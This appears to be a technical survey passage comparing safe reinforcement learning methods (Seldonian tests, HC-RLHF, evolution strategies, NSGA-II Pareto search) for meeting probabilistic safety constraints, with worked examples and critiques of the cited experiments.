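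Certifying a policy this way takes far more data than testing it directly. A direct test of 1,000 48-step episodes would use 48,000 samples. With ε at 15%, a policy would pass if its observed violation rate were at most about 13%. But the test would cover only that policy, whereas the certificate covers all 145 policies.

### The option of returning nothing

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposed letting a class of methods called *Seldonian algorithms* return "No Solution Found" when the data are insufficient to show that a solution is safe. The engineer then needs a fallback, which can be the existing system. The paper points out that an algorithm that always refuses also meets the safety guarantee, so designers should try to make refusals rare.

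Refusals lower the expected return, so they affect how much risk a policy should take. On the example frontier, suppose the fallback never violates the limit and earns 10, and the engineer can run 1,000 test episodes. A policy that aims for exactly 5% will almost always fail the test. The best target is about 2.9%, which gives an expected return of 16.5 after allowing for occasional failed tests, compared with 18.9 if no test were necessary.

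*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian approach to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns their preferences, and training adjusts the language model to score highly on the reward model. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trains a separate cost model for harmfulness and limits the average cost of the responses. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, adds a safety margin to this limit during training, then tests the finished model on 4,000 held-out prompts. If the upper confidence bound on the average cost exceeds the limit, HC-RLHF returns no model. The guarantee therefore covers average harmfulness, not the probability of a harmful response.

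The test did not make the models less helpful than those trained with Safe RLHF. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o mini judged the HC-RLHF version of Llama 3.2 3B more helpful than the Safe RLHF version in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29. The results for Qwen2.5 3B were similar. But a stricter constraint can't raise the highest achievable reward, so the gain in helpfulness probably comes from better optimisation or from chance. The methods may also differ in more than the constraint, since Chittepu and colleagues describe a variant of REINFORCE for HC-RLHF.

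Chittepu and colleagues didn't measure how much the test reduces helpfulness, which would require training with and without it. Their settings suggest that the reduction is small compared with the one caused by the training margin. At 90% confidence with 4,000 prompts, the test requires the average cost to be about 0.02 standard deviations below the limit. The training margin is about half a standard deviation if the batch size in their formula is 128, the total across four processors, and nearly one standard deviation if it is 32, the number on each processor. The training margin is therefore at least 24 times as large as the test requires. The researchers enlarge it deliberately, because training checks the constraint repeatedly on the same data and can make a model look safer than it is.

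Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by training a smaller model 30 times. None of the resulting models was unsafe, which is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the 10% they allowed. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test rejects unsafe models. In a separate experiment with five increasingly strict limits and one run at each, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Chittepu and colleagues don't report how helpful the models were under the stricter limits, where helpfulness would be most likely to drop.

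A designer who finds that the testing margin lowers return too much can accept a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts Seldonian methods, which make it likely that the policy in use satisfies the constraint, with conformal methods, which limit the expected loss only on average. Suppose a training procedure produces a policy with violation probability p = 3% four times out of five and one with p = 13% otherwise. The average is exactly 5%, so the procedure meets an average guarantee at ε = 5%. But one policy in five breaks the constraint, so the procedure fails a requirement of 95% confidence. The average guarantee may suit a company that trains a separate policy for each of many sites and cares about the total number of accidents. It suits the operator of a single plant less well, because the plant's only policy may be one with p = 13%.

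## Do evolutionary methods lose less return than policy gradients?

When testing is limited, a policy needs the same safety margin whichever method trained it. An evolutionary method can therefore lose less return only by finding better policies or by using more of the allowed risk. Several groups report that their evolutionary methods earned more return than policy gradients while staying within a limit, but they limited an expected cost or required safety in every scenario. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, constrained the probability of a violation but didn't compare their method with a policy gradient. The question is still open, although existing experiments show where an advantage might come from.

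### Perturbing the parameters

An evolution strategy tries out random variations of a policy and moves towards the ones that do well. Each update has three steps:

1. Draw N random vectors v₁, …, v_N with one entry per policy parameter, each from a standard normal distribution.
2. Run an episode with the parameters θ + σvᵢ for each i, and record its score Fᵢ. The constant σ sets the size of the variations.
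3. Replace θ with θ + (α/σN) Σᵢ Fᵢvᵢ, where α is the step size.

This is closely related to the policy gradient. The difference is that an evolution strategy randomises the parameters instead of the actions, so it differentiates the logarithm of the parameters' probability density, which gives v/σ. Therefore

∇E[F(θ + σv)] = E[F(θ + σv) v]/σ.

If F is the indicator I(C > d), the right-hand side is the gradient of the violation probability, averaged over the variants around θ. Many versions run the variants in pairs, θ + σv and θ − σv, and use the difference between their scores, which cancels much of the noise.

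An evolutionary method needs only one number per episode. There is no need to identify which action in a 1,000-step episode caused a violation, and neither the policy nor the score has to be differentiable. The score can be a pass or fail, a rank among the policy variants, or the cost of the worst episode, and the policy can be deterministic.

### Rare violations are still rare

An evolution strategy does not differentiate the constraint, but it still has to estimate it from episodes. With 20 episodes per update, as in Belzner and Wirsing, a policy with violation probability p = 5% shows no violations 36% of the time, and one with p = 2% shows none 67% of the time. When there are no violations, an update based only on the indicator contains no information about safety, as with a policy gradient. A search that keeps the variant with the best results is also likely to choose one that was lucky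 in the episodes sampled.

An evolution strategy's gradient estimate can be noisier than a policy gradient's. In the driving example where 4% of fast trips exceed the limit, the policy gradient from 1,000 trips had a relative error of 22% with one decision per trip, and 224% with 100 decisions of which only one mattered. An evolution strategy with σ = 0.1 has an error of about 447% in both cases. Extra decisions add no noise because it perturbs θ only once per trip, but it is less noisy than the policy gradient only when a trip has more than 400 decisions. Raising σ to 1 reduces the error to 54%, but the estimate is then 17% too low because it averages over very different policies.

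The noise grows with the number of parameters rather than the number of decisions. One of Belzner and Wirsing's policies has 320 weights, and 20 random vectors can move it in at most 20 independent directions per update, so chance determines most of each update. Progress depends on averaging over thousands of updates.

### Weighting return by confidence

Belzner and Wirsing's algorithm, SNES, calculates two evolution-strategy updates from the same episodes. One raises the return and the other reduces the number of unsafe steps. SNES combines them, giving the first a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w.

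To set w, SNES counts the safe and unsafe episodes seen so far in training and calculates the Bayesian confidence c that the violation probability is at most ε, starting from a uniform prior. If the designer requires confidence c₀, then

w = max(0, c − c₀)/(1 − c₀).

With c₀ = 98%, SNES gives the return no weight until the confidence exceeds 98%. It weights return and cost equally at 99%, and gives the cost almost no weight as the confidence approaches 100%.

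In the first of two test tasks, an agent earned reward for staying close to a randomly moving particle, but at most 15% of episodes could have more than a set number of collisions (one or four, depending on the version). Over five runs of 60,000 episodes, the share of safe episodes settled just above the required 85%. In the second task, an agent crossed a small grid with a moving obstacle, and at most 10% of episodes could exceed the allowed number of collisions. The final share of safe episodes was well above the required 90%. Belzner and Wirsing attribute this to the fastest route to the target, which also gave the obstacle less time to hit the agent. If they are right, the agent lost little or no return by being safer than required.

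They also tested a simpler rule, which replaces the confidence with the observed share of safe episodes, p̂:

w = max(0, p̂ − (1 − ε))/ε.

Over 12 runs on the first task, this rule made the policy safer than required and gave lower returns than SNES. Belzner and Wirsing attribute the difference to SNES's use of confidence.

The formulas suggest a different explanation, which is how steeply each rule raises w, the weight on the return. Under the simpler rule, w is zero when p̂ is 85% and reaches 0.5 only at 92.5%. If training balances at w = 0.5, the policy uses only half of its allowed risk, even if the estimate of p is exact. This is like the proportional control described earlier, which settles away from the limit. SNES's weight rises much more steeply because its evidence accumulates. After 10,000 episodes, w goes from zero to nearly 1 as the observed share of safe episodes rises from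 85.7% to 86.3%, so SNES behaves more like a controller with memory. A rule that used the same long record without the Bayesian calculation might do equally well.

SNES's record mixes episodes from the current policy with those from all earlier ones, so its safety estimate can lag behind changes in the policy. Suppose the first 10,000 episodes are 95% safe and the policy then becomes riskier, with only 80% of episodes safe. SNES's confidence that the policy meets the constraint would stay above 98% for about another 17,000 episodes. After an unsafe start, SNES underestimates the safety of a policy that has since improved, as happened on the grid. Belzner and Wirsing caution that their training estimates come from a changing policy and that SNES can still produce policies that break the constraint. They therefore test the policy separately on up to 1,000 new episodes.

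The episodes in the record also come from the perturbed variants, not from the policy the engineer will deploy. If random perturbations make a policy less safe, SNES will push the final policy to be safer than required.

The violation counter in the printed SNES pseudocode also needs correcting, because it subtracts the running total of safe episodes from the size of a single batch. After two batches of 20 episodes, all safe, it gives −20 violations instead of 0.

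### Ranking policies instead of pricing violations

Stochastic ranking, which Runarsson and Yao introduced in 2000, handles a constraint by sorting a population of candidates instead of penalising violations. It repeatedly compares neighbours. If both meet the limit, the one with the higher return goes first. Otherwise, the one with the smaller violation usually goes first, but with a set probability the method compares their returns instead. This gives promising candidates just outside the limit a chance to survive. Candidates within the limit gain nothing from extra safety, so the ranking itself doesn't encourage policies to be safer than required.

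*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) adds this ranking to a hybrid of evolution and gradient-based learning. A population of policies explores the environment, and a separate learner trains on all the recorded experience. At regular intervals, a copy of the learner replaces the lowest-ranked policy in the population. When Hu and colleagues penalised cost only in the learner, selection still favoured policies with high returns, and the population filled the records with high-cost episodes. On one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, the cost fell at first but then rose again, even under a heavy penalty.

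Their algorithm, ECRL, therefore ranks the population on both return and cost. It also gives each member its own Lagrange multiplier and stores the costs of 100 recent episodes. When the learner's copy joins the population, ECRL adjusts the copy's multiplier by the average excess cost in 32 of those episodes. This average is steadier than the excess cost of the latest episode alone.

Hu and colleagues tested ECRL on five simulated robots and limited the expected average torque to 0.4. Every method met the limit on Ant, where ECRL's return was similar to that of RCPO, a Lagrangian method. No method met it on HalfCheetah or Walker2d, although ECRL came closest. Only ECRL met it on Hopper and Swimmer, but its return wasn't clearly higher. These results concern average cost, and they don't compare evolution with policy gradients because ECRL's final policy comes from its gradient-based learner.

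The multiplier λ in the baseline, RCPO, may also have been too small. It started at 0.001, with a step size of 0.00001. The average torque can't exceed 1, so each update adds at most 0.000006. If RCPO updates λ once per 1,000-step episode, a run of one million steps can raise it only to 0.007. When Hu and colleagues tested fixed penalties, values up to 0.1 often led to high returns and high violations. ECRL's population started with random multipliers between 0 and 1, and the learner used them when it trained on the population's experience. ECRL may therefore have done better partly because it penalised cost more. The ranking probably helped too, since a version with the multipliers and buffer but no ranking did worse on most tasks.

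### A factory where the score arrives at the end

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present ACERL, their successor to ECRL, in *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. ACERL replaces the gradient-based learner with an evolution strategy that scores each variant by its position in the stochastic ranking. The policy assigns transport jobs to vehicles on a factory floor, where new jobs arrive and vehicles break down. The reward depends on when the last job finishes, the cost is the average delay per job, and the agent receives both only at the end of the episode.

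ACERL trains on several recorded factory situations and ranks variants only against others tested on the same one, so that a variant doesn't score well merely because its jobs were easy. It trains more often on situations where returns tend to fall far short of the best so far.

ACERL met a delay limit of 50 in 100% of cases on the eight training situations and 97% on eight new ones, using five seeds and 30 tests of each policy. The policy-gradient baseline RCPOM, which extends RCPO, met it in 60% and 63%. ACERL also finished the jobs sooner than the learned baselines. This large advantage fits the theory, because a policy gradient gains little from recording every step if the reward and cost arrive only at the end.

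The experiment doesn't measure how much return was lost to the constraint. ACERL was both safer and more productive than RCPOM, so RCPOM's poor training explains at least part of the difference. ACERL may also have been more cautious than the constraint requires. The stated constraint is on expected delay, but ACERL runs each variant for one episode and penalises it if that episode exceeds the limit. A policy with an average delay of 40 that sometimes reaches 60 meets the stated constraint, but it will rank lower if its one episode exceeds the limit. Training therefore discourages individual violations and has no ε to set how many are acceptable.

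### A test before every step

An ordinary evolution strategy moves θ after every batch, even if the new policy turns out to be worse. Diouane, Lucchi and Patil (2022), in *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization*, check each step before accepting it:

1. Combine the best variants into a direction and try a step of size σ along it.
2. Reject the trial policy if its estimated cost exceeds the limit by more than a tolerance proportional to σ.
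3. Accept it if its estimated score improves by at least a constant times σ². Otherwise, keep the old policy.
4. Increase σ after a success and reduce it after a failure.

They prove that σ shrinks to zero and that some sequence of the policies approaches a policy that meets the constraint and can't be improved by any small permitted change. That policy may be only a local optimum.

The proof requires the error in the score to shrink in proportion to σ², so halving σ takes about 16 times as many episodes. It also requires the error in the constraint to stay within its tolerance with probability 1, which no finite sample can guarantee when the constraint is on a violation probability. If a policy has p = 5%, 1,000 episodes could contain no violations. The estimate would then be zero, which is outside the tolerance when σ is small. The theorem would need a weaker assumption to apply to probabilistic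 constraints.

Diouane and colleagues tested their method, PCCES, on five tasks with limits on expected cost, using ten seeds. Its final policies met the limit on all five. CPO exceeded the limit, while RCPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO kept costs low but had lower returns than PCCES on three tasks. The Lagrangian methods would show this pattern if they were too cautious, but also if they were poorly trained.

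In *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli add evolution to a gradient-based learner. Their method, Safety-Oriented Search, uses unsafe states from past episodes to choose mutations that should make the policy safer. They report safer policies on Safety Gym without a loss of return. However, the search tries to reduce cost rather than reach a chosen violation probability, so nothing in it stops the policy from becoming safer than ε requires.

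### Training on the worst scenarios

The search described in *SMC-ES* sets a stricter goal than any of these. A scenario consists of a starting state and a fixed sequence of random disturbances, so that an engineer can replay it exactly with a different policy. The goal is a policy that never violates a safety constraint in any scenario and has the highest possible *worst* return. SMC-ES approaches it in a loop:

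1. Choose a varied set of scenarios and train a policy on them with an evolution strategy.
2. Run the policy on new random scenarios. If it is always safe and always earns at least a stated minimum, return it.
3. Otherwise, add the scenarios in which it failed to the training set and train again.

To save time, each update uses only the scenarios with the worst combinations of low return and high cost. The first round of training averages over these scenarios, while later rounds use the lowest return and the highest cost among them. An augmented Lagrangian combines return and cost into one score.

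The final check establishes with 99% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios, where a failure is a safety violation or a return below a set minimum. The paper reports this minimum, which is a much stronger statement about a policy than its average return.

The paper compared SMC-ES with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on six tasks in which a robot gets more reward for moving faster but must stay below a speed limit. The results for those eight are averages from an earlier benchmark, where the algorithms limited speed violations but did not try to eliminate them.

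| Task | SMC-ES: minimum return, with no violations | Lowest-cost baseline: average return; cost | Highest-return baseline: average return; cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,288 | 6,621; 0 | 6,621; 0 |
| Ant | 3,016 | 3,157; 3.6 | 3,297; 23.6 |
| Walker2d | 3,099 | 3,072; 3.7 | 3,210; 19.2 |
| Hopper | 1,574 | 1,716; 5.4 | 1,716; 5.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,956 | 3,025; 0 | 3,337; 1.1 |
| Swimmer | 158 | 60; 17.3 | 109; 22.9 |

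On the first five tasks, SMC-ES's minimum return is between 3% and 11% below the highest average return of any baseline. Its average is probably above its minimum, so the real gap is probably smaller. On Swimmer, its minimum return is 44% above the best baseline's average, even though that baseline had a cost of 22.9. Unused risk can't explain that difference, because SMC-ES took less risk and got a higher return.

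Small differences in the table may be due to chance. When the researchers added noise to the robots' sensors and motors, SMC-ES's minimum return rose from 1,574 to 1,644 on Hopper and from 6,288 to 6,336 on Humanoid. Noise should make a task harder, so the search probably did not find the best policy in the noiseless versions.

The paper also reports results of the safety test on 25 published policies for four standard walking tasks, where falling or a similar failure counted as unsafe. Only six passed, including four of the 22 trained with gradient-based methods and two of the three trained with a random search method closely related to evolution strategies. The sample is tiny, and the test did not account for returns, so the random-search policies may simply have been more cautious.

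### How the worst case creates its own overshoot

A designer who allows a violation probability of ε wants a return of J*(ε), but SMC-ES searches for a policy that never violates the constraint. On the earlier example frontier, J*(x) = 10 + 40√x, such a policy achieves a return of at most 10, while the best policy with ε = 5% achieves 18.9. If a high-return route violates the constraint in one scenario out of 100, the search discards it as soon as that scenario enters the training set.

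The verification step doesn't restore this return. It nominally allows a failure probability of 1%, but the policy has to complete well over 1,000 scenarios without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, the policy needs a failure probability of about 0.01% or less.

Maximising the worst return can also lower average return when safety isn't an issue. Suppose two policies are always safe. One earns 10 in every scenario, while the other earns 9 in 1% of scenarios and 20 in the rest. SMC-ES ranks the first higher, although the second earns about twice as much on average. This loss arises because the method optimises the worst return instead of the average, not because it leaves risk unused.

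In some tasks no policy is safe in every scenario. If other vehicles hit a delivery robot on 2% of trips whatever it does, some policies can still satisfy a constraint with ε = 5%, but the SMC-ES problem has no solution because it requires safety in every scenario.

How much return this caution loses depends on the task. A robot can run steadily just below a speed limit, so avoiding the last few violations loses little return. This may be why SMC-ES did so well on the speed-limit tasks. A robot crossing a floor with randomly placed obstacles may need long detours to avoid every collision, but the paper doesn't include such tasks.

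SMC-ES can't use the unused risk by allowing violations in 5% of its training scenarios. The loop adds scenarios because the policy failed in them, so such scenarios are far more common in the training set than in reality. A policy might fail in 20 of 120 training scenarios and still have a true violation probability below 5%. The search would have to estimate p on new random scenarios and use the added ones only to find where the policy needs improvement.

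### Very small robot controllers

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of search to train neural networks small enough for a cheap microcontroller. Each network had two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons and needed at most 7.5 kilobytes of memory. The two tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a quadrotor to a target. After each successful test, the search enlarged the set of starting states and trained the policy again.

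The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a gradient-based method, with a Lagrange multiplier for the safety constraints. Cao and colleagues also tried both methods with the network correcting a conventional linear controller instead of acting alone. For each version they trained five network sizes and counted how many passed a safety test at ε = 1% with 99% confidence:

| Task and control rate | SAC | SAC with controller | Evolution | Evolution with controller |
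|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, 50 Hz | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Cart, 100 Hz | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Quadrotor, 50 Hz | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Quadrotor, 100 Hz | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The evolutionary policies also had much higher minimum returns. On the cart at 50 Hz without the controller, the average minimum across network sizes was 462 for evolution and 7 for SAC. With a gap this large, SAC had clearly not learned the task reliably, so we can learn little from this result about how much return excess caution loses.

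The numbers of passes are out of five network sizes, not five repetitions, so they don't show how much the result for any one size depends on luck. The amount of training also differed greatly. Evolution took one to four hours for the cart and sometimes more than ten for the quadrotor, on up to 1,000 processor cores. SAC had one million steps, or about three hours on one core. Evolution could also retrain on every scenario in which it had failed, while SAC could not. The test was harder for evolution in one respect, because it had to pass on the enlarged sets of starting states and also meet its minimum return.

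Network size also affected the evolution strategy. Without the linear controller, it failed on the quadrotor with the smallest networks. Among the networks that passed, larger ones tended to be safe for a smaller range of starting states. Cao and colleagues attribute the smaller range to how difficult it is to estimate a gradient with many parameters.

The statistical guarantee limits the failure rate only for scenarios like the simulated ones, and it didn't always carry over to real robots. On the real quadrotor, the evolutionary policy without the linear controller completed its course. The version with the controller crashed at both control rates, although in simulation it had passed the test at every network size and had a larger safe range. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the controller's inaccurate model of the aircraft.

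### What a fair comparison needs

The experiments differ in what they constrained and how much training each side received:

| Method | Constraint | Tasks and repetitions | Training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRL | Expected torque | 5 tasks; 5 test runs | 1 million steps for every method |
| ACERL | Expected delay | 16 factory situations; 5 seeds | 1 million steps for every learned method |
| PCCES | Expected cost | 5 tasks; 10 seeds | 300 or 500 iterations, against as many epochs of 30,000 steps |
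| SMC-ES | Every scenario | 6 speed-limit tasks | Own runs on a computing cluster, against published results |
| Micro policies | Every scenario | 2 tasks, 2 control rates, 5 network sizes | Up to 1,000 cores, against 1 million steps on one core |
| SNES | Probability | 2 tasks; 5 runs | 60,000 or 20,000 episodes; no policy gradient |

A direct test would give an evolution strategy and a policy gradient the same limit d, the same ε and the same number of environment steps, including any used for verification. Evolution strategies usually need more steps, because they reduce a whole episode to a single score, but they spread easily over many processors. On the standard Humanoid task, SMC-ES took less than 17 hours on its cluster. By the paper's estimate, the same work would take about 10,900 hours on one core, compared with 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor for four gradient-based methods.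 The test should report both running time and the number of episodes, because an engineer with a fast simulator may care more about time, while one who trains on real robots will care about episodes.

A fair comparison requires tuning both methods equally carefully, including the multiplier's starting value and step size for the policy gradient, and σ and the number of variants for the evolution strategy. If one method can retrain on its failures, the other should be able to as well. Both should also search the same kinds of policy, because the frontier depends on which kinds are allowed.

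The researchers should then freeze each policy and measure its p and return on new episodes, without the perturbations used in training. They could train each method at several values of ε, plot return against measured p, and compare the curves at the same p. Comparing returns at the same *requested* ε isn't enough, because one policy may end with a p of 2% and the other with 6%. If one method's curve is higher, it finds better policies. If the curves coincide but one method's policies end with p further below ε, that method leaves more of the allowed risk unused.

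This requires measuring p precisely enough. With 10,000 test episodes and p = 5%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. On the example frontier, that corresponds to a return of about 0.2, so a difference of 0.1 in return between two policies would mean little. Repeating the training runs matters at least as much, because a single run may have done well by luck.

Experiments should also vary the search method separately from the way of enforcing the constraint. SNES differs from an ordinary Lagrangian policy gradient in both respects, so even if SNES clearly did better, researchers couldn't tell which difference was responsible. Belzner and Wirsing suggest adding their confidence weight to policy gradient methods. Researchers could then test both an evolution strategy and a policy gradient, each with a confidence weight and with an ordinary multiplier. If the policy gradient with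 the confidence weight did as well as SNES, the gain would come from how the weight is set rather than from the evolutionary search.

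## What changes when the search looks for a whole Pareto front?

Most of the methods so far need a value of ε before training starts, and a designer who changes it has to train again. A search can instead treat lowering the violation probability p as a second objective, alongside raising the expected return J. It produces a set of policies with different trade-offs between the two. The designer measures both quantities for each policy and picks the one with the highest return among those with p ≤ ε.

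### Dominance

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy with a return of 8 that violates the limit in 2% of episodes dominates one with a return of 7 that violates it in 3%. If one policy has a higher return and the other violates the limit less often, neither dominates. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. With J and p as the objectives, it is the rising part of the return–violation frontier.

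A Pareto search can keep compliant policies that a fixed multiplier misses. In the earlier coin example, no value of λ selected the third policy, C, which earns 9 and violates the limit in 5% of episodes. Neither A (a return of 5 and no violations) nor B (a return of 15 and violations in 10% of episodes) dominates C, so a Pareto search keeps it, and a designer with ε = 5% can choose it. If the agent may toss a fair coin between A and B, however, that mixture dominates C, because it earns 10 on average with the same 5% violation rate.

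Kotecha and del Rio Chanona (2025), who propose *MORSE*, a method for managing supply chains, give this weakness of weighted sums as one reason to search for a whole front. Another remedy is to replace the weighted sum with Chebyshev scalarisation, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best available value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and scores the policy by the largest result. Here the best values are a return of 15 and a violation probability of zero. If one unit of return counts as much as one percentage point of risk, A scores 10 for its low return, B scores 10 for its risk, and C scores 6. The formula selects the policy with the lowest score, which is C.

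Choosing from a set also avoids some causes of overshoot. The search has no multiplier that can rise too far, and it can compare policies by p itself instead of a stricter bound. But the set may have gaps. Suppose ε = 5% and the nearest candidates violate the limit in 2% and 7% of episodes. The designer then has to take the safer policy. On the earlier example frontier, J*(x) = 10 + 40√x, that policy's return is 15.7, which is 3.3 less than the best compliant policy's.

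The search also trains policies that nobody will deploy, including some with a very high p. In a simulator this only wastes computing time, but on a real robot it can cause accidents. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore keeps safety as a constraint and looks for the best compromises among the other objectives. Its algorithms aim to avoid violations throughout training, but the designer has to start with a strictly safe policy and know its constraint costs.

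### How NSGA-II sorts candidates

NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues introduced in 2000, is a widely used evolutionary algorithm for several objectives. It maintains a population of N candidates, and each generation has three steps:

1. Combine and mutate the parameters of existing candidates to create N new ones, and score them on every objective.
2. Pool the old and new candidates. Those that no other candidate dominates get rank 1. Set them aside, give rank 2 to those that none of the remaining candidates dominates, and continue until every candidate has a rank.
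3. Fill the next generation in order of rank. If only part of a rank fits, keep the candidates in the emptiest regions of it.

To find the empty regions, NSGA-II calculates a *crowding distance*. For each objective, it takes the gap between a candidate's two neighbours and divides it by the whole range of that objective within the rank. The crowding distance is the sum of these fractions, and the candidates at either end get an infinite distance so that they survive. For seven policies, including the three above, the result is:

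| Policy | Return | Violation probability | Rank | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0% | 1 | Infinite |
| D | 8 | 2% | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 9 | 5% | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 15 | 10% | 1 | Infinite |
| E | 7 | 3% | 2 | Infinite |
| F | 8 | 6% | 2 | Infinite |
| G | 6 | 7% | 3 | Infinite |

If the next generation has room for only three policies, NSGA-II keeps A, B and C and drops D. This gives a good spread, but a designer with ε = 4% would lose the best compliant policy and have to use A, whose return is 3 lower. NSGA-II spreads candidates along the whole front because it has no information about which part the designer will use. A designer who knows roughly where ε will be could discard policies with p far above that value, leaving more room for useful ones.

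### Evolving a reactor controller

Kotecha, Bloor and colleagues (2025), in *MORL4PC*, used NSGA-II to evolve the weights of a neural network that controls a simulated chemical reactor. The network reads the reactor's temperature and the concentration of the starting material, and it sets the temperature of the cooling water. One objective is to keep the concentration close to a target. The other is to minimise the total of

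α(T_c − T)² + β I(shutdown),

where T_c and T are the temperatures of the cooling water and the reactor, I is 1 if an emergency shutdown occurs and 0 otherwise, and α and β are constants.

The cost objective therefore adds a fixed penalty, β, for a shutdown and doesn't track the probability of one separately. Suppose β is 100. A policy with heat costs of 50 and no shutdowns has the same expected cost as one with heat costs of 40 and a shutdown in 10% of runs. If both follow the target equally well, they occupy the same point on the front, although the second is much riskier. A designer who wants shutdowns in at most 1% of runs would need to make the shutdown probability a separate objective and run each candidate policy enough times to estimate it.

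In one test, deposits gradually reduced the reactor's heat transfer. Switching between policies from the front kept the concentration much closer to its target than using one policy throughout, at a similar cost.

Switching policies mid-episode can violate a probabilistic constraint even if each policy satisfies it, because each policy's p describes only complete episodes under that policy. Suppose the cost limit is 15. One policy incurs a cost of 10 in the first half of every episode and none in the second, and another does the reverse. Neither ever exceeds the limit, but an operator who switches from the first policy to the second halfway through incurs 20 and exceeds it every time. The engineer therefore has to test the switching rule as a separate policy.

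In *MORSE*, Kotecha and del Rio Chanona apply the approach to profit, transport emissions and delivery times, and add CVaR to account for the worst outcomes. CVaR is less restrictive as an objective than as a limit, because the designer can still measure p for each policy on the front and use it to choose between them. But CVaR ranks policies differently from p, so the search may already have discarded the policy with the best return at the chosen p.

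### Trading the mean against the variance

The strongest theory for this kind of search comes from problems without a sequence of decisions. Neumann and Witt (2021), in *Runtime Analysis of Single- and Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms for Chance Constrained Optimization*, consider n items with random weights. The task is to choose at least k of them so that their total weight stays within W with probability 1 − ε, and to make W as small as possible. If the weights are independent and normally distributed, this means minimising

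μ + K√v,

where μ and v are the mean and variance of the total, and K is the (1−ε)-quantile of a standard normal distribution (1.28 for ε = 10%).

A search that minimises this formula directly can get stuck. Neumann and Witt construct a problem with steady items, which have a variance of 1, and slightly lighter items with a variance of 2. The best selection includes all the steady items. But the square root rises more slowly as v grows, so once a selection contains many of the lighter items, replacing one with a steady item adds more to the mean than it subtracts from the second term. The search would have to replace many at once to improve the selection.

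A simple evolutionary algorithm that keeps one selection and usually changes only a few items at a time almost always needs exponential time to solve this problem. In 30 runs at each size, it reached the best selection before the trap 10 times with 100 items and never with 2,000. The trap is nearly as good as the best selection, though. With 100 items, W is about 510,010 for both, and they differ by about 0.02.

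Neumann and Witt's alternative treats μ and v as two objectives and keeps every selection that no other dominates. Their algorithm, GSEMO, solves the trap problem in an expected time that grows no faster than n³ log n. In general it finds a set that contains the best selection for every ε up to 50%, so the user doesn't have to choose ε in advance. For example, the value of W for three selections might be:

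| Mean; standard deviation | ε = 50% | ε = 10% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100; 20 | **100** | 125.6 | 161.8 |
| 110; 10 | 110 | **122.8** | 140.9 |
| 125; 3 | 125 | 128.8 | **134.3** |

The full front can contain exponentially many selections, but a second version of the algorithm needs to keep only the front's corners, of which there are at most n². Each corner minimises some weighted sum of μ and v. Minimising weighted sums is enough to find the selection with the lowest μ + K√v, because that function is concave in μ and v, and a concave function reaches its lowest value over a polygon at a corner.

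In a sequential task, μ and v would be the mean and variance of the cumulative cost C, and the return would be a third objective. *3-Objective Pareto Optimization for Problems with Chance Constraints* (2023) also uses three objectives. A designer could then choose ε and d after training and take the policy with the highest return that satisfies μ + K√v ≤ d. As with the Cantelli constraint, μ and v are usually easier to estimate than the probability of a rare violation.

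The guarantees don't carry over, however. The cost of an episode is often far from normally distributed, as it was for Canary's policies, so the formula can help produce a shortlist, but the engineer still has to count violations. The bounds on running time no longer apply, because an early action can change every later state, whereas exchanging one item leaves the weights of the others unchanged. Once return is a separate objective, the corners aren't enough, because the best compliant policy may lie in a dip, as C does.

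### Raising every objective at once

Two papers at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, use gradients to train sets of policies. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, represent the whole set with one neural network. Besides the state, the network receives a list of weights that sets the importance of each objective. Their algorithm, CoMOGA, updates the policy for a given list of weights as follows:

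1. Estimate the gradient of each objective and each expected cost.
2. Find the smallest change in the parameters that should raise every objective by a minimum amount, in proportion to its weight, while keeping every expected cost within its limit.
3. Shorten the change if it goes outside the trust region.

If a cost is already too high, the update ignores the objectives and only reduces the cost. CoMOGA then trains the shared network to imitate the updated policies. Like CPO, it doesn't carry a Lagrange multiplier from one update to the next.

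A weighted sum, by contrast, can lower one objective to raise another that has a larger gradient. Suppose the gradients of two objectives are (10, 0) and (−1, 1), the weights are equal, and steps have length at most 1. A step along the weighted sum raises the first objective by 9.9 and lowers the second by 0.9. CoMOGA's step raises them by 3.8 and 0.5.

The same rule limits how much of the front CoMOGA can cover. Once a policy is on the front, moving along it means lowering one objective to raise another, which the rule forbids. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policies may cover only a narrow part of the front. Their convergence proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and shows that a modified version of CoMOGA approaches a policy that maximises *some* weighted sum of the objectives. The proof therefore doesn't show that CoMOGA can find policies in a dip in the front.

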